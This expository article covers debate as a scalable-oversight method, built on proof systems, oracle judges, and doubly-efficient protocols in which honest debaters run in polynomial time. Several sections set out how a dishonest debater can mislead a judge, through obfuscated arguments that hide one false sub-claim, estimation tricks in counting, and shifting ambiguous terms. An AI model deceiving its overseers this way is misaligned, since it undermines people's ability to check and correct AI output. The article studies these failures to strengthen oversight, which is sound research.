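# Debate protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps

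## Debate as a proof system with a human judge

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a human judge. One, called Alice by convention, defends an answer, and the other, Bob, disputes it. They take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each debater for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate*, along with a theorem about how much a judge with little time could learn from a debate.

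That theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest debater might need more steps than any physical machine could finish, so later work has tried to design debates in which a real system could carry out the honest strategy. Understanding that work requires some terms from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

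### The supervision problem

Suppose a company trains a language model to draft legal contracts, and somebody has to label each draft as good or bad. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) chose this example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* because a single wrong character can ruin a contract, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A useful label has to reflect whether every passage is right, and only human judgement can settle what "right" means here. But training needs a great many labels, and paying a lawyer to read an entire contract for each one is not feasible.

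*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a much shorter output. A model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and returns one bit per law, indicating whether the company has broken it. Even though the output is short, a supervisor who has not read the records cannot tell whether it is correct.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes it in its research agenda. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines the task as correctly rewarding the behaviour people intend, even when they cannot judge that behaviour efficiently. Ordinary training methods cover tasks that people can demonstrate, and tasks they could never perform but can recognise success at, such as a robot doing a backflip. With the contract, people can neither demonstrate the task nor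 recognise success.

Irving and his co-authors based their hope for debate on the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any human. But the novice can have a second copy of AlphaZero reply, let the two copies finish the game, and then count the score, which almost anyone can do. For debate to work the same way, lying has to be harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his co-authors say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

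### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theorists have studied this arrangement since 1985 under the name of interactive proofs. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a claim is true. The verifier may toss coins that the prover cannot see. A proof system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, with probability above 2/3 in the usual definition. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability 1/3 or more. The exact fractions hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the conversation and take the majority result.

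Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, describe a standard example. The prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. After twenty rounds, a lying prover has less than one chance in a million of guessing correctly every time, and the verifier never needs to know how to compare networks.

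Debate adds a second prover. The theoretical papers mostly use "prover" and "verifier" for what the rest of the literature calls "debater" and "judge". Each protocol prescribes an honest strategy for whichever debater defends the correct answer. Completeness now means that the judge accepts a correct claim if Alice plays honestly, no matter what Bob does. Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim if Bob plays honestly, no matter what Alice does.

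Debate has a weaker soundness guarantee than a proof system with one prover, where the verifier is safe even if the prover lies. The judge in a debate needs one of the two systems to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find this assumption the most worrying part of the approach. The usual defence is that the game is zero-sum, so a debater gains by exposing the other's falsehoods, but this works only if refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

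### Time, memory and transcripts

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n². An exponential-time algorithm takes something like 2ⁿ steps. For an input of length 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a machine running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough criterion for what a computer can do in practice.

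NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, or witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is deciding whether a given 600-digit number has a factor below some limit. Finding such a factor may be infeasible, but anyone given one can check it with a single division.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins a game of Go with a cap on the number of moves. It also includes counting the primes below 2ⁿ, since a program can check the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. PSPACE contains NP because a program can try every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory.

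A transcript is the full step-by-step record of a computation, and T denotes its length. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors define it as a string of T bits, one for each step, with the final bit as the output. The transcript of a contract review would list each clause, the question asked about it, the answer, the running tally and the final verdict. A person with enough patience could read a transcript of polynomial length, but one of exponential length would be too long even to store.

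Two theorems from around 1990 show how little a verifier may need to do. The first, IP = PSPACE, states that a polynomial-time verifier can check the result of any PSPACE computation by questioning a single prover. The second, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), states that a prover can rewrite any NP proof so that a verifier who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of catching an error. This appears to solve the contract problem without a second debater.

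### Human judgement as an oracle

However, both theorems require the computation to be specified in full mathematical detail. A lawyer can judge whether a competent reader could take a clause in two ways, but nobody can write out that judgement as a program and inspect it.

Debate theory therefore models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question as a string of bits and returns yes or no. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can also write down a question, or query, and receive the answer in a single step. In the instruction "go through the contract, ask of every clause whether it is ambiguous, and reject the draft if any clause is", the loop is the program and the question about ambiguity is the query. Search results or camera readings can be oracle answers too, since a program also has to accept them as given. The newest debate protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive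 Debate* (2026), also represents human judgement as an oracle.

Formally, the debaters and the judge all have access to the oracle, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret that access differently for each. When a debater consults the oracle, the AI model is predicting from its training what a person would say, whereas the judge's queries have to be answered by a real person. The formal setup doesn't account for systematic human error, because it treats whatever the oracle answers as correct, even if people reliably misjudge a certain kind of clause.

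A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party gets access to the same arbitrary oracle. Most results in complexity theory relativize, but IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not.

### Why one prover fails

Chang and his co-authors proved that IP = PSPACE fails relative to an oracle. They used the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions that are n bits long. With access to the oracle, this problem is easily in PSPACE, because a program can ask the questions one at a time and use a single bit to track whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd.

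Suppose the number is odd and a prover tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier of this. The verifier can make only polynomially many queries, and there are 2ⁿ possible questions, so for large n there is some question that it asks with probability below 1/3. Flipping the oracle's answer to that question makes the number of "yes" answers even and the claim false. If the prover behaves exactly as before, the verifier can detect the change only by asking the flipped question. It accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3, so it accepts the false one with probability above 1/3, which violates soundness. Chang and colleagues pair up oracles in this way to show that any given verifier errs on at least a third of all oracles at every sufficiently large n. If the oracle's answers come from coin tosses, the probability that the verifier is right at every n is zero.

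The PCP theorem fails for a related reason. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow considers the problem of deciding whether an oracle answers "yes" to any question of a given length. This problem is in NP, because any question whose answer is "yes" is a witness. Fortnow lets the verifier read up to nᵏ bits of the proof, for some fixed k, and makes the questions n²ᵏ bits long. The verifier then cannot read enough of the proof to learn which question to ask. For some oracles, no rewriting of the proof solves this problem.

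Fortnow uses algebra to explain why the theorems are true without an oracle and false with one. The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logical statements into polynomials, with "and" becoming multiplication, and then evaluates them at numbers other than 0 and 1. This method doesn't work on a human judge, who can't answer questions about such inputs. For example, a lawyer can say whether clause 14 is ambiguous, but not whether it would be if its first letter were replaced by the number 7 in a finite field.

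### What the second debater restores

The counting problem becomes easy to judge again when a second debater competes with the first. Suppose n = 10, which gives 1,024 questions. Alice claims that 517 of them have the answer "yes", so the number is odd. She must then split her total between the first and second half of the list, say 260 and 257, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 517. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that one in the same way. After ten splits, a single question is left, which the judge puts to a human.

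If Alice's total is false, at least one of the counts she gives for the two halves is false at every stage, so Bob can follow the error down to the last question, which the judge could not have found alone. If her total is true and she reports every count truthfully, Bob has no false number to pick. Irving and colleagues describe this game for counting primes, where the last step is a primality test. The argument still holds if a human answer replaces that test, because the game only puts ordinary questions to the oracle.

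This works for problems well beyond counting. Long before anyone proposed debate for AI, *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) showed that two competing players and a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, relative to any oracle. Without an oracle, the judge needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, but the paper also showed that with a random oracle, no fixed polynomial number of bits suffices for all of PSPACE.

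AISI's alignment team has turned the lesson into a rule, which Chen and colleagues quote: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This seems right when people do the judging. When a program can check the answer, the classical results apply unchanged. The rule is a weak filter, though, because a theorem can relativize and still require debaters that nobody could build. The rule also doesn't make a second debater necessary, since Chen and colleagues need only one prover when a few wrong oracle answers would not change the outcome.

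In the counting game, the judge asks a human only one question, but an honest Alice has to know the answers to all 1,024 questions before she can state her total. At n = 100, she would need 1.3 × 10³⁰ answers. An honest Bob has the same problem when he tries to find an error in her total.

Every debate protocol therefore requires two kinds of work: the steps the honest debater must simulate and the queries the judge makes. The number of steps determines whether an actual AI system could play the honest side. The debaters answer their own queries by prediction, so training needs human labour only for the judge's queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include both counts in their definition of a debate protocol, along with the judge's running time, and place no limit on the dishonest debater's computation. They call a debate doubly-efficient when the honest debaters run in polynomial time and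 the judge does far less work than they do, ideally making the same number of queries however long the contract is.

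## Why the original protocol asks too much of the honest debater

The counting game is a special case of a general theorem. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate between two perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time. The debate in their proof is short enough for the judge to read in full.

### How debate reaches PSPACE

The judge is a polynomial-time program that reads a question and anything the debaters say, then answers yes or no. If the debaters say nothing, the judge can decide only problems in P. If Alice can make one statement, it can decide any problem in NP, because she can supply the witness. If Bob can then reply, Alice wins when she has a statement that survives every reply he could make, and the judge can decide problems that are probably outside NP.

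Each further turn adds another "for some statement" or "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as a polynomially long chain of "for some" and "for every" with an easy check at the end.

Debate under these rules can't decide problems outside PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why in a footnote to *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. A program can work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn, and it needs only enough memory to hold one transcript at a time. Since debate can also decide every problem in PSPACE, DEBATE = PSPACE.

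*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea to a model that long predates AI debate, the alternating machines of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981). An ordinary nondeterministic machine accepts an input if at least one of its possible runs accepts. An alternating machine also has branching points where every continuation must accept. Bob in effect chooses the continuation at these points, and Alice chooses at the points where only one continuation needs to accept. The problems that alternating machines decide in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

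Feige and Kilian (1997) later studied two competing provers who try to convince a polynomial-time verifier, and found protocols for PSPACE that take fewer rounds than a single prover needs. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these protocols rely on non-relativizing algebra, so the proofs don't carry over to a human judge. Feige and Kilian's provers also have unlimited computing power.

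### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem lets the judge read the whole transcript, but a judge needs to read only a tiny part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a circuit, meaning a network of AND and OR gates, computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, then checks the gate. If the circuit has about a million gates, the gate number takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23 in total. In general, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates.

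The same method works on the judge of any debate. A polynomial-time judge is a computation, so Alice can write out what the judge would have done with the full transcript, and Bob can point to a wrong step. The judge then needs to read only O(log n) bits for every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems debate can decide with O(log n) bits read are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the question.

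No judge can do much better than this. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those it has already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read. When the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. A judge that tosses coins and may err a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. Proving a slightly higher lower bound would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. A bound of log₂ n + 6 for some problem in NP would show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound proved so far for any explicit problem is about 5n.

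For an example question of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is log₂ of a million with the constants left out. If the original judge's check needs a circuit of a trillion gates, the formula still gives only 43 bits. However, these are bits of text, and the proof treats the judge as a circuit that everyone can inspect. The paper leaves open how the count changes when some steps need human judgement, and whether the logarithmic bound still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

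### What the honest side has to compute

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears just four short statements, but Alice should have opened with Alaska only if she had an answer to Bali, to every other place Bob could have named, and to anything he could say in defence of each.

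Suppose each debater speaks twenty times and has ten plausible things to say at each turn. There are 10⁴⁰ possible debates, and the judge reads only one of them. To be certain that her opening wins, Alice needs a good response to everything Bob might say at each of his twenty turns, so she has to check 10²⁰ lines of play. A machine checking a billion lines a second would take over 3,000 years. The number of lines grows exponentially with the length of the debate, so unless the problem has structure that Alice can exploit, she cannot identify a winning opening in any reasonable time.

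Debates about long computations have the same difficulty. If the debaters halve a simulation of 2⁵⁰ steps the way they halved the list in the counting game, they reach a single step after fifty rounds. But an honest Alice has to run about 10¹⁵ steps before she can make her first claim.

No cleverer strategy can let honest Alice and honest Bob both play in polynomial time on every problem in PSPACE. If one did, anyone could run the two against each other in front of the judge and always get the right verdict, because honest Alice wins when the claim is true and honest Bob wins when it is false. That would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, which almost no complexity theorist thinks is possible. A protocol for realistic debaters therefore has to cover fewer problems.

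Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. Strong Go programs choose good moves without searching the whole tree, and a debater might choose good arguments in the same way. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that they had hoped a model's "clever representations" would let it unpack just the relevant parts of an argument too large for anyone to write out. By December 2020, they considered this hope overly optimistic.

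### Obfuscated arguments

The dishonest side can use obfuscated arguments, a strategy that works precisely because both debaters have limited computing power. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many parts that both debaters can know it contains a flaw while neither can find it. Factoring is the clearest example, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in its general form.

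Suppose Alice claims that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure that checks whether a number violates conditions that every prime satisfies. The test shows that 8,051 is composite, but it doesn't give them a factor.

Alice argues that the number is prime anyway. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. So she divides the candidates into nine intervals, 2–9, 10–19 and so on up to 80–89, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Eight of her nine claims are true. Bob has to choose the interval he disputes, and Alice then splits it into single numbers. If he chooses 80–89 and then 83, the judge does one division and Bob wins. If he chooses any other interval, he is disputing a true claim and can't win.

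Bob can factor 8,051 by trying every candidate. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, which has about 10³⁰⁸ candidates below its square root. No known algorithm factors such numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, so Bob can only guess. If Alice splits each interval into q parts and only one part contains a factor, he guesses right with probability 1/q. He has to be right at all d levels, so his chance of winning is 1/q^d. That is one in a million with ten intervals and six levels, and about one in 10³⁰⁸ for RSA-2048. Repeating the debate until he wins would take about q^d attempts, as many as there are claims at the bottom of the tree.

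Alice's side costs almost nothing. She only has to cut intervals into pieces, and she doesn't need to know where the factor is.

The judge could instead reject any long argument that Bob doubts, even when Bob can't point to an error. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat any long, correct argument by claiming it contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a large argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano found no way to tell the two apart without checking enough steps to find the flaw.

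They don't expect the factoring argument to fool anyone. Bob could explain that failing to find a factor proves little because factors are hard to find, and that the proof that the primality test works is much easier to check. But the strategy doesn't depend on number theory. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that seems as likely true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, because if A is false the first is false, and if A is true the second is false, since F is false. Bob doesn't know which. Alice can split each assertion again with a new undecided statement, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of them false.

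Barnes and colleagues show that even the counting game fails when the debaters can only estimate large totals. Suppose the list has 2³⁰ questions, about a billion. Both debaters know the true total and can count stretches of up to 1,024 questions exactly, but can only estimate longer ones. Alice overstates the total by eight. She estimates the count for each half and adjusts the two figures to add up to the false total, which puts an excess of about four in each half. Bob's estimate is too rough to reveal an error of four in half a billion, so he picks a half at random. The excess shrinks at every split, and most of Alice's counts for short stretches are exactly right. Bob has to guess until he reaches a stretch of 2,048, whose two halves he can count. If the eight errors fall in eight different stretches of that size, his chance of reaching a stretch with an error is 1 in 65,536.

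### The experiments with human debaters

Researchers already knew that perfect play could be intractable. Barnes and Christiano then found in experiments that people can often construct such situations deliberately, in ordinary language.

In the second half of 2019, the team at OpenAI had people play all three roles. Two debaters who understood a physics problem stood in for advanced AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge did not know the subject. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer within ten minutes more than 90% of the time.

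At first the debaters exchanged free text. The dishonest ones dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Even very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable. The team then introduced rounds in which each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's. After each round, the debate continued on only one disputed claim.

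This led to a problem with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, a dishonest debater could argue that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice together with the air when the opponent disputed the spill. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy can't see what has happened since, so it can't adapt its definition to the current dispute. Humans can't be copied, so the team designed substitutes, such as bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, with unbounded debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose witnesses may be exponentially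 long.

Cross-examination did not help with arguments that neither debater fully understood. In one test, Barnes played both sides of a question about two pipes squirting water. She was convinced that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was. The judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The team did not want to rely on that, because a judge can't weigh two large arguments against each other in an unfamiliar field.

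The team tried several further changes. Debaters lost a small part of their score if they chose to continue on a particular claim, which stopped a dishonest debater from dragging out the game. They could also state probabilities, which the team scored for accuracy because rewarding wins alone would favour a debater who claimed 99.99% over one who honestly said 98%. A debater who knew that one of two claims was false, but not which, could give the first a probability of 50% and the second a probability of 0% given that the first was true.

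None of this solved the problem. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Their honest arguments weren't easy to judge either. Two of them had about 30 sub-claims each, even with less than half of the tree expanded, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single sub-claim to side with the honest debater.

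This evidence comes from a small group working on one type of question, and the team had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still take it as a sign that debaters are likely to end up using obfuscation in some settings. That seems plausible for trained models, because the strategy is simple and training rewards whatever wins.

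### Why equal ability does not rescue the honest side

In training, Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model, so Bob knows whatever Alice knows. This protects him when Alice lies and knows where her argument is weak, but not when she obfuscates, because then she doesn't know the weak point either. For example, she can instantly divide a range of numbers into intervals, but finding which interval contains the factor requires solving the factoring problem. Bob's reply can therefore be infeasible even though he is as strong a player as Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* identifies this as the obstacle to using the 2018 theorem in practice, because Bob has to work out for himself which sub-claim is false, and that can be much harder than producing the sub-claims.

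Cross-examination can't solve this problem. If Bob asks copies of Alice about any interval, they all answer that it contains no factor. Her position is false but consistent, so he has no contradiction to show the judge.

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons for suspicion can be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy, without being able to derive this from anything a layperson could check.

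Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only the conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. Limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is like NP except that the verifier can toss coins. The debaters can still write out their whole arguments and search each other's for errors, and according to one of the replies to readers, debate would probably run much like this in practice.

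When everything is written out, an argument that a person can follow may be far longer than the reasoning the model used. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains that such an argument can be infeasible to produce even if its length is polynomial. If the length grows with the square of the model's own computation, a million steps become a trillion. Doubly-efficient debate accepts the extra length and has Alice write down every step. The later protocols keep the recursive splitting and either ask Bob for probabilities or restrict how much a conclusion may depend on a few sub-claims.

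## Checking one step of a written computation

Doubly-efficient debate restricts Alice to claims about computations that a real system can finish. She claims that a given set of instructions, applied to a given input, leads to the answer "yes". The instructions correspond to an oracle machine, M, which must answer within T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of the input. For the contract, the instructions could be a checklist: go through the clauses in order, ask whether each one is ambiguous, count the ambiguous ones, and approve the draft if there are at most two.

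Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin with deterministic human judgement, where the same question always gets the same answer. They treat this case as a warm-up for random judgement and say that its proofs are closely related to classical ones. They give two protocols for it, each with a proof of only a few lines.

### The formal definition

A debate protocol consists of three programs with access to the oracle: A plays honest Alice, B plays honest Bob, and V is the judge. In a (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol, A and B each run for at most P_time steps, while V runs for at most V_time steps and makes q queries.

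Such a protocol decides a set of yes-or-no questions with completeness c > 1/2 and soundness s < 1/2 if it meets two conditions. When the correct answer is yes, V accepts with probability at least c in a debate between A and any opponent B′. When the correct answer is no, V accepts with probability at most s in a debate between B and any opponent A′.

The limit P_time applies to A and B but not to A′ and B′, so an honest debater with a fixed amount of computation has to beat a liar with any amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this requirement as a formal version of the intuitive goal that telling the truth should be easier than lying. If the limit applied to both sides, a protocol could qualify merely because a convincing lie takes slightly longer than P_time to find, and it might fail as soon as somebody trained a larger model.

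The original debate theorem fits the same definition with no bound on P_time. A doubly-efficient protocol needs P_time to be polynomial in the input length n. V_time may grow at most linearly with n and with the query length l, and q must grow more slowly than n, ideally not at all. If c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins, and the protocol decides the questions deterministically. Otherwise the judge can reduce the error by repeating the debate, as in an interactive proof.

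Each question also defines a zero-sum game, in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts and Bob's is the probability that it rejects. If the correct answer is yes, Alice can guarantee at least c by playing A, so she gets at least c in any equilibrium. If the correct answer is no, Bob can likewise guarantee at least 1 − s by playing B. Training that reached an equilibrium would therefore produce correct verdicts with at least these probabilities. The theorems show that a good strategy exists and runs in polynomial time, but they don't show that training will find it.

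### Halving the computation

The first protocol uses the machine's configurations. A configuration is everything needed to resume a paused computation: the contents of the memory, the machine's current position in it, and the next instruction. S is the number of bits needed to write down a configuration.

Alice claims that M, started on the input, reaches an accepting configuration after T steps. She states the configuration halfway through. Bob says which half of the computation is false. That half becomes the new claim, and Alice states its middle configuration. After log₂ T rounds, the disputed part is one step long. The judge carries out that step, asking a human when the step contains a query, and compares the result with Alice's claim.

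Suppose a contract has eight clauses, each counted as one step, and clauses 2, 5 and 7 are ambiguous. The checklist ends with a count of three, so it rejects the draft. Alice wants the draft approved and claims a final count of two. She correctly says that the count after clause 4 is one. Bob replies that her claim about the second half is false, because clauses 5 to 8 take the count from one to three. Alice then correctly says that the count after clause 6 is two, and Bob disputes her claim about clauses 7 and 8.

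Only clauses 7 and 8 remain, and Alice has to give the count after clause 7. If she says three, she is claiming that clause 8 lowers the count to two, which the judge can reject without asking anyone. If she says two, she is claiming that clause 7 is clear, so the judge asks a human about clause 7, and Alice loses.

The general proof uses the same argument. If the correct answer is yes, Alice runs M once and reports the true configurations. Her claims about every stretch of the run are then correct, so the last step passes the check whichever halves Bob picks.

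If the correct answer is no, Alice's opening claim is false. A false claim about a stretch always has a false half, because if both halves were correct, M would pass through the stated middle and reach the stated end. This holds whatever middle Alice chooses, even if she has unbounded computing power. Bob can find the false half by running M from the start of each half and comparing the results with Alice's configurations. He does this in every round until a single false step remains, which the judge checks.

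Bob has to start his reruns from the configurations Alice has stated, even if they never occur in the true computation. The reruns take at most T steps in the first round, T/2 in the second and so on, which adds up to less than 2T. Simulating one step can take O(log T) time, because the machine's position in memory is a number with that many bits. The honest debaters therefore need O(T log T) time. The judge reads about log T configurations of S bits each and runs one step, which takes O(S log T) time and at most one query. Theorem 5.1 gives these bounds for every computation with T steps and S bits of memory.

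The printed rules swap two cases by mistake. Bob is supposed to send a 1 if the first half is false and a 0 if the second half is false, but the printed protocol continues with the second half after a 1 and with the first half after a 0. If only the first half were false, an honest Bob would end up disputing a true claim and lose. The mistake appears both in the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in November 2023 and in the one they published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their soundness proof requires the debate to continue with the half that Bob calls false, as in the contract example. Switching the two cases fixes the protocol, and the theorem still holds.

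### The same rules with a shorter computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that many classical proofs about PSPACE use this halving argument. In a footnote to *Debate is efficient with your time*, they sketch how debaters with unlimited computing power would play the same game on a computation of exponential length. The rules are nearly the same in both settings, but Theorem 5.1 counts the honest debaters' steps, so it is useful only when T is small enough for somebody to simulate.

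With T = 2²⁰, the debate takes 20 rounds and Alice simulates about a million steps. With T = 2¹⁰⁰, it takes 100 rounds, which a judge could still follow, but Alice has to simulate about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. If a configuration has 1,000 bits, the judge's reading grows fivefold, from roughly 20,000 bits to 100,000, while Alice's work grows by a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

A short computation also protects Bob from obfuscated arguments. In the factoring argument, Alice chose how to split the claim, and Bob could not tell in feasible time which part was false. Here the instructions fix every step in advance, and Bob can rerun any half that Alice describes, since it has fewer than T steps. If the instructions are "try every number up to 89 as a factor of 8,051", he finds the false step at 83. For RSA-2048, no debater could finish running the same instructions, so the theorem gives no practical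 guarantee.

The judge also has more to read when the computation uses a lot of memory. The starting configuration includes the input, so S is at least as long as the contract. Suppose the contract has 2,000 words, or about 100,000 bits, and the review takes 2²⁰ steps. Leaving out constant factors, the judge has to process 20 configurations of 100,000 bits, or two million bits in total. Running the whole review would take only about a million steps. A computer would do this reading and the human would still answer only one question, but the debate wouldn't reduce the computer's work.

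### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues describe a more severe form of the memory problem, in which a state is too large to describe to the judge. In their formal example, a machine runs for 2ⁿ steps and its state is longer than the whole debate, so Alice can describe the start, middle and end of a stretch of the computation only vaguely. Exponentially many precise states may fit her description of the middle. Some follow from a possible starting state and others lead to a possible end state, even if none does both. Bob can't establish which half is false with polynomially many questions, because Alice can adapt each new detail to the half he is attacking.

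Cross-examination removes this freedom. Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate about, for example, bit 40 of the state after step 1,000. This copy has no information about which half is in dispute. If its answers are consistent, Bob can treat them as though Alice had written down every state before the debate began, and trace the error to a single step that involves only a few bits. If Alice then changes one of those bits to make the step look right, Bob asks several fresh copies about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

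This is how cross-examination lets unbounded debaters reach NEXP. Alice cannot send a witness of 2ⁿ bits, but her copies can report any bit the judge needs, as though reading from a fixed text. An honest Alice must still know that text, so this result again assumes she does exponential work. It also assumes that Bob, being a copy of Alice, can predict her copies' answers.

Barnes and colleagues suspected that training on such a game could be unstable. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent and perfectly predictable to its own copies, but the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they choose different moves and have no private way to coordinate. They thought the team game has no equilibrium.

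Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination more broadly. Both debaters and the judge can question copies that don't communicate with each other, and the judge can read selected parts of the debate without reading the rest. A developer can make a copy of a language model by running the model again without the earlier messages.

### Writing out the whole transcript

The second protocol needs only one exchange. Alice writes out the entire transcript of M, ending in a 1 for "yes". Bob gives the number of a step he considers wrong and the places in the transcript that it depends on. The judge reads those places, works out what the step should have produced, and compares it with what Alice wrote. Alice wins if they match, and otherwise Bob wins.

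In the contract example, Alice would write the count after each of the eight clauses. Bob would point to clause 7, and the judge would look at its text and the counts before and after it, then ask a human whether the clause is ambiguous.

An honest Alice always passes, because every step of the true transcript is correct. If the correct answer is no, the true transcript ends in a 0, so a transcript ending in a 1 must be wrong somewhere. Bob runs M himself and finds a step that doesn't follow from what Alice wrote before it. The judge has to confirm that the last bit is a 1, since otherwise a dishonest Alice could write out the true transcript ending in a 0, and Bob would have no error to point to. The printed rules leave this check implicit. The judge also needs to know that Bob has listed the right places, which is easy if the places each step reads are fixed in advance, as they are in a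 circuit.

Both debaters simulate M once, so they again need O(T log T) time. A step that contains a query may depend on up to l earlier bits, because the question can be l bits long, and each of those bits has an address of about log T bits. The judge therefore needs O(l log T) time and makes at most one query. This is Theorem 5.3, and its bounds do not depend on S. With the 2,000-word contract and a question about a clause of 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, the judge handles roughly 80,000 bits of addresses instead of two million bits of configurations.

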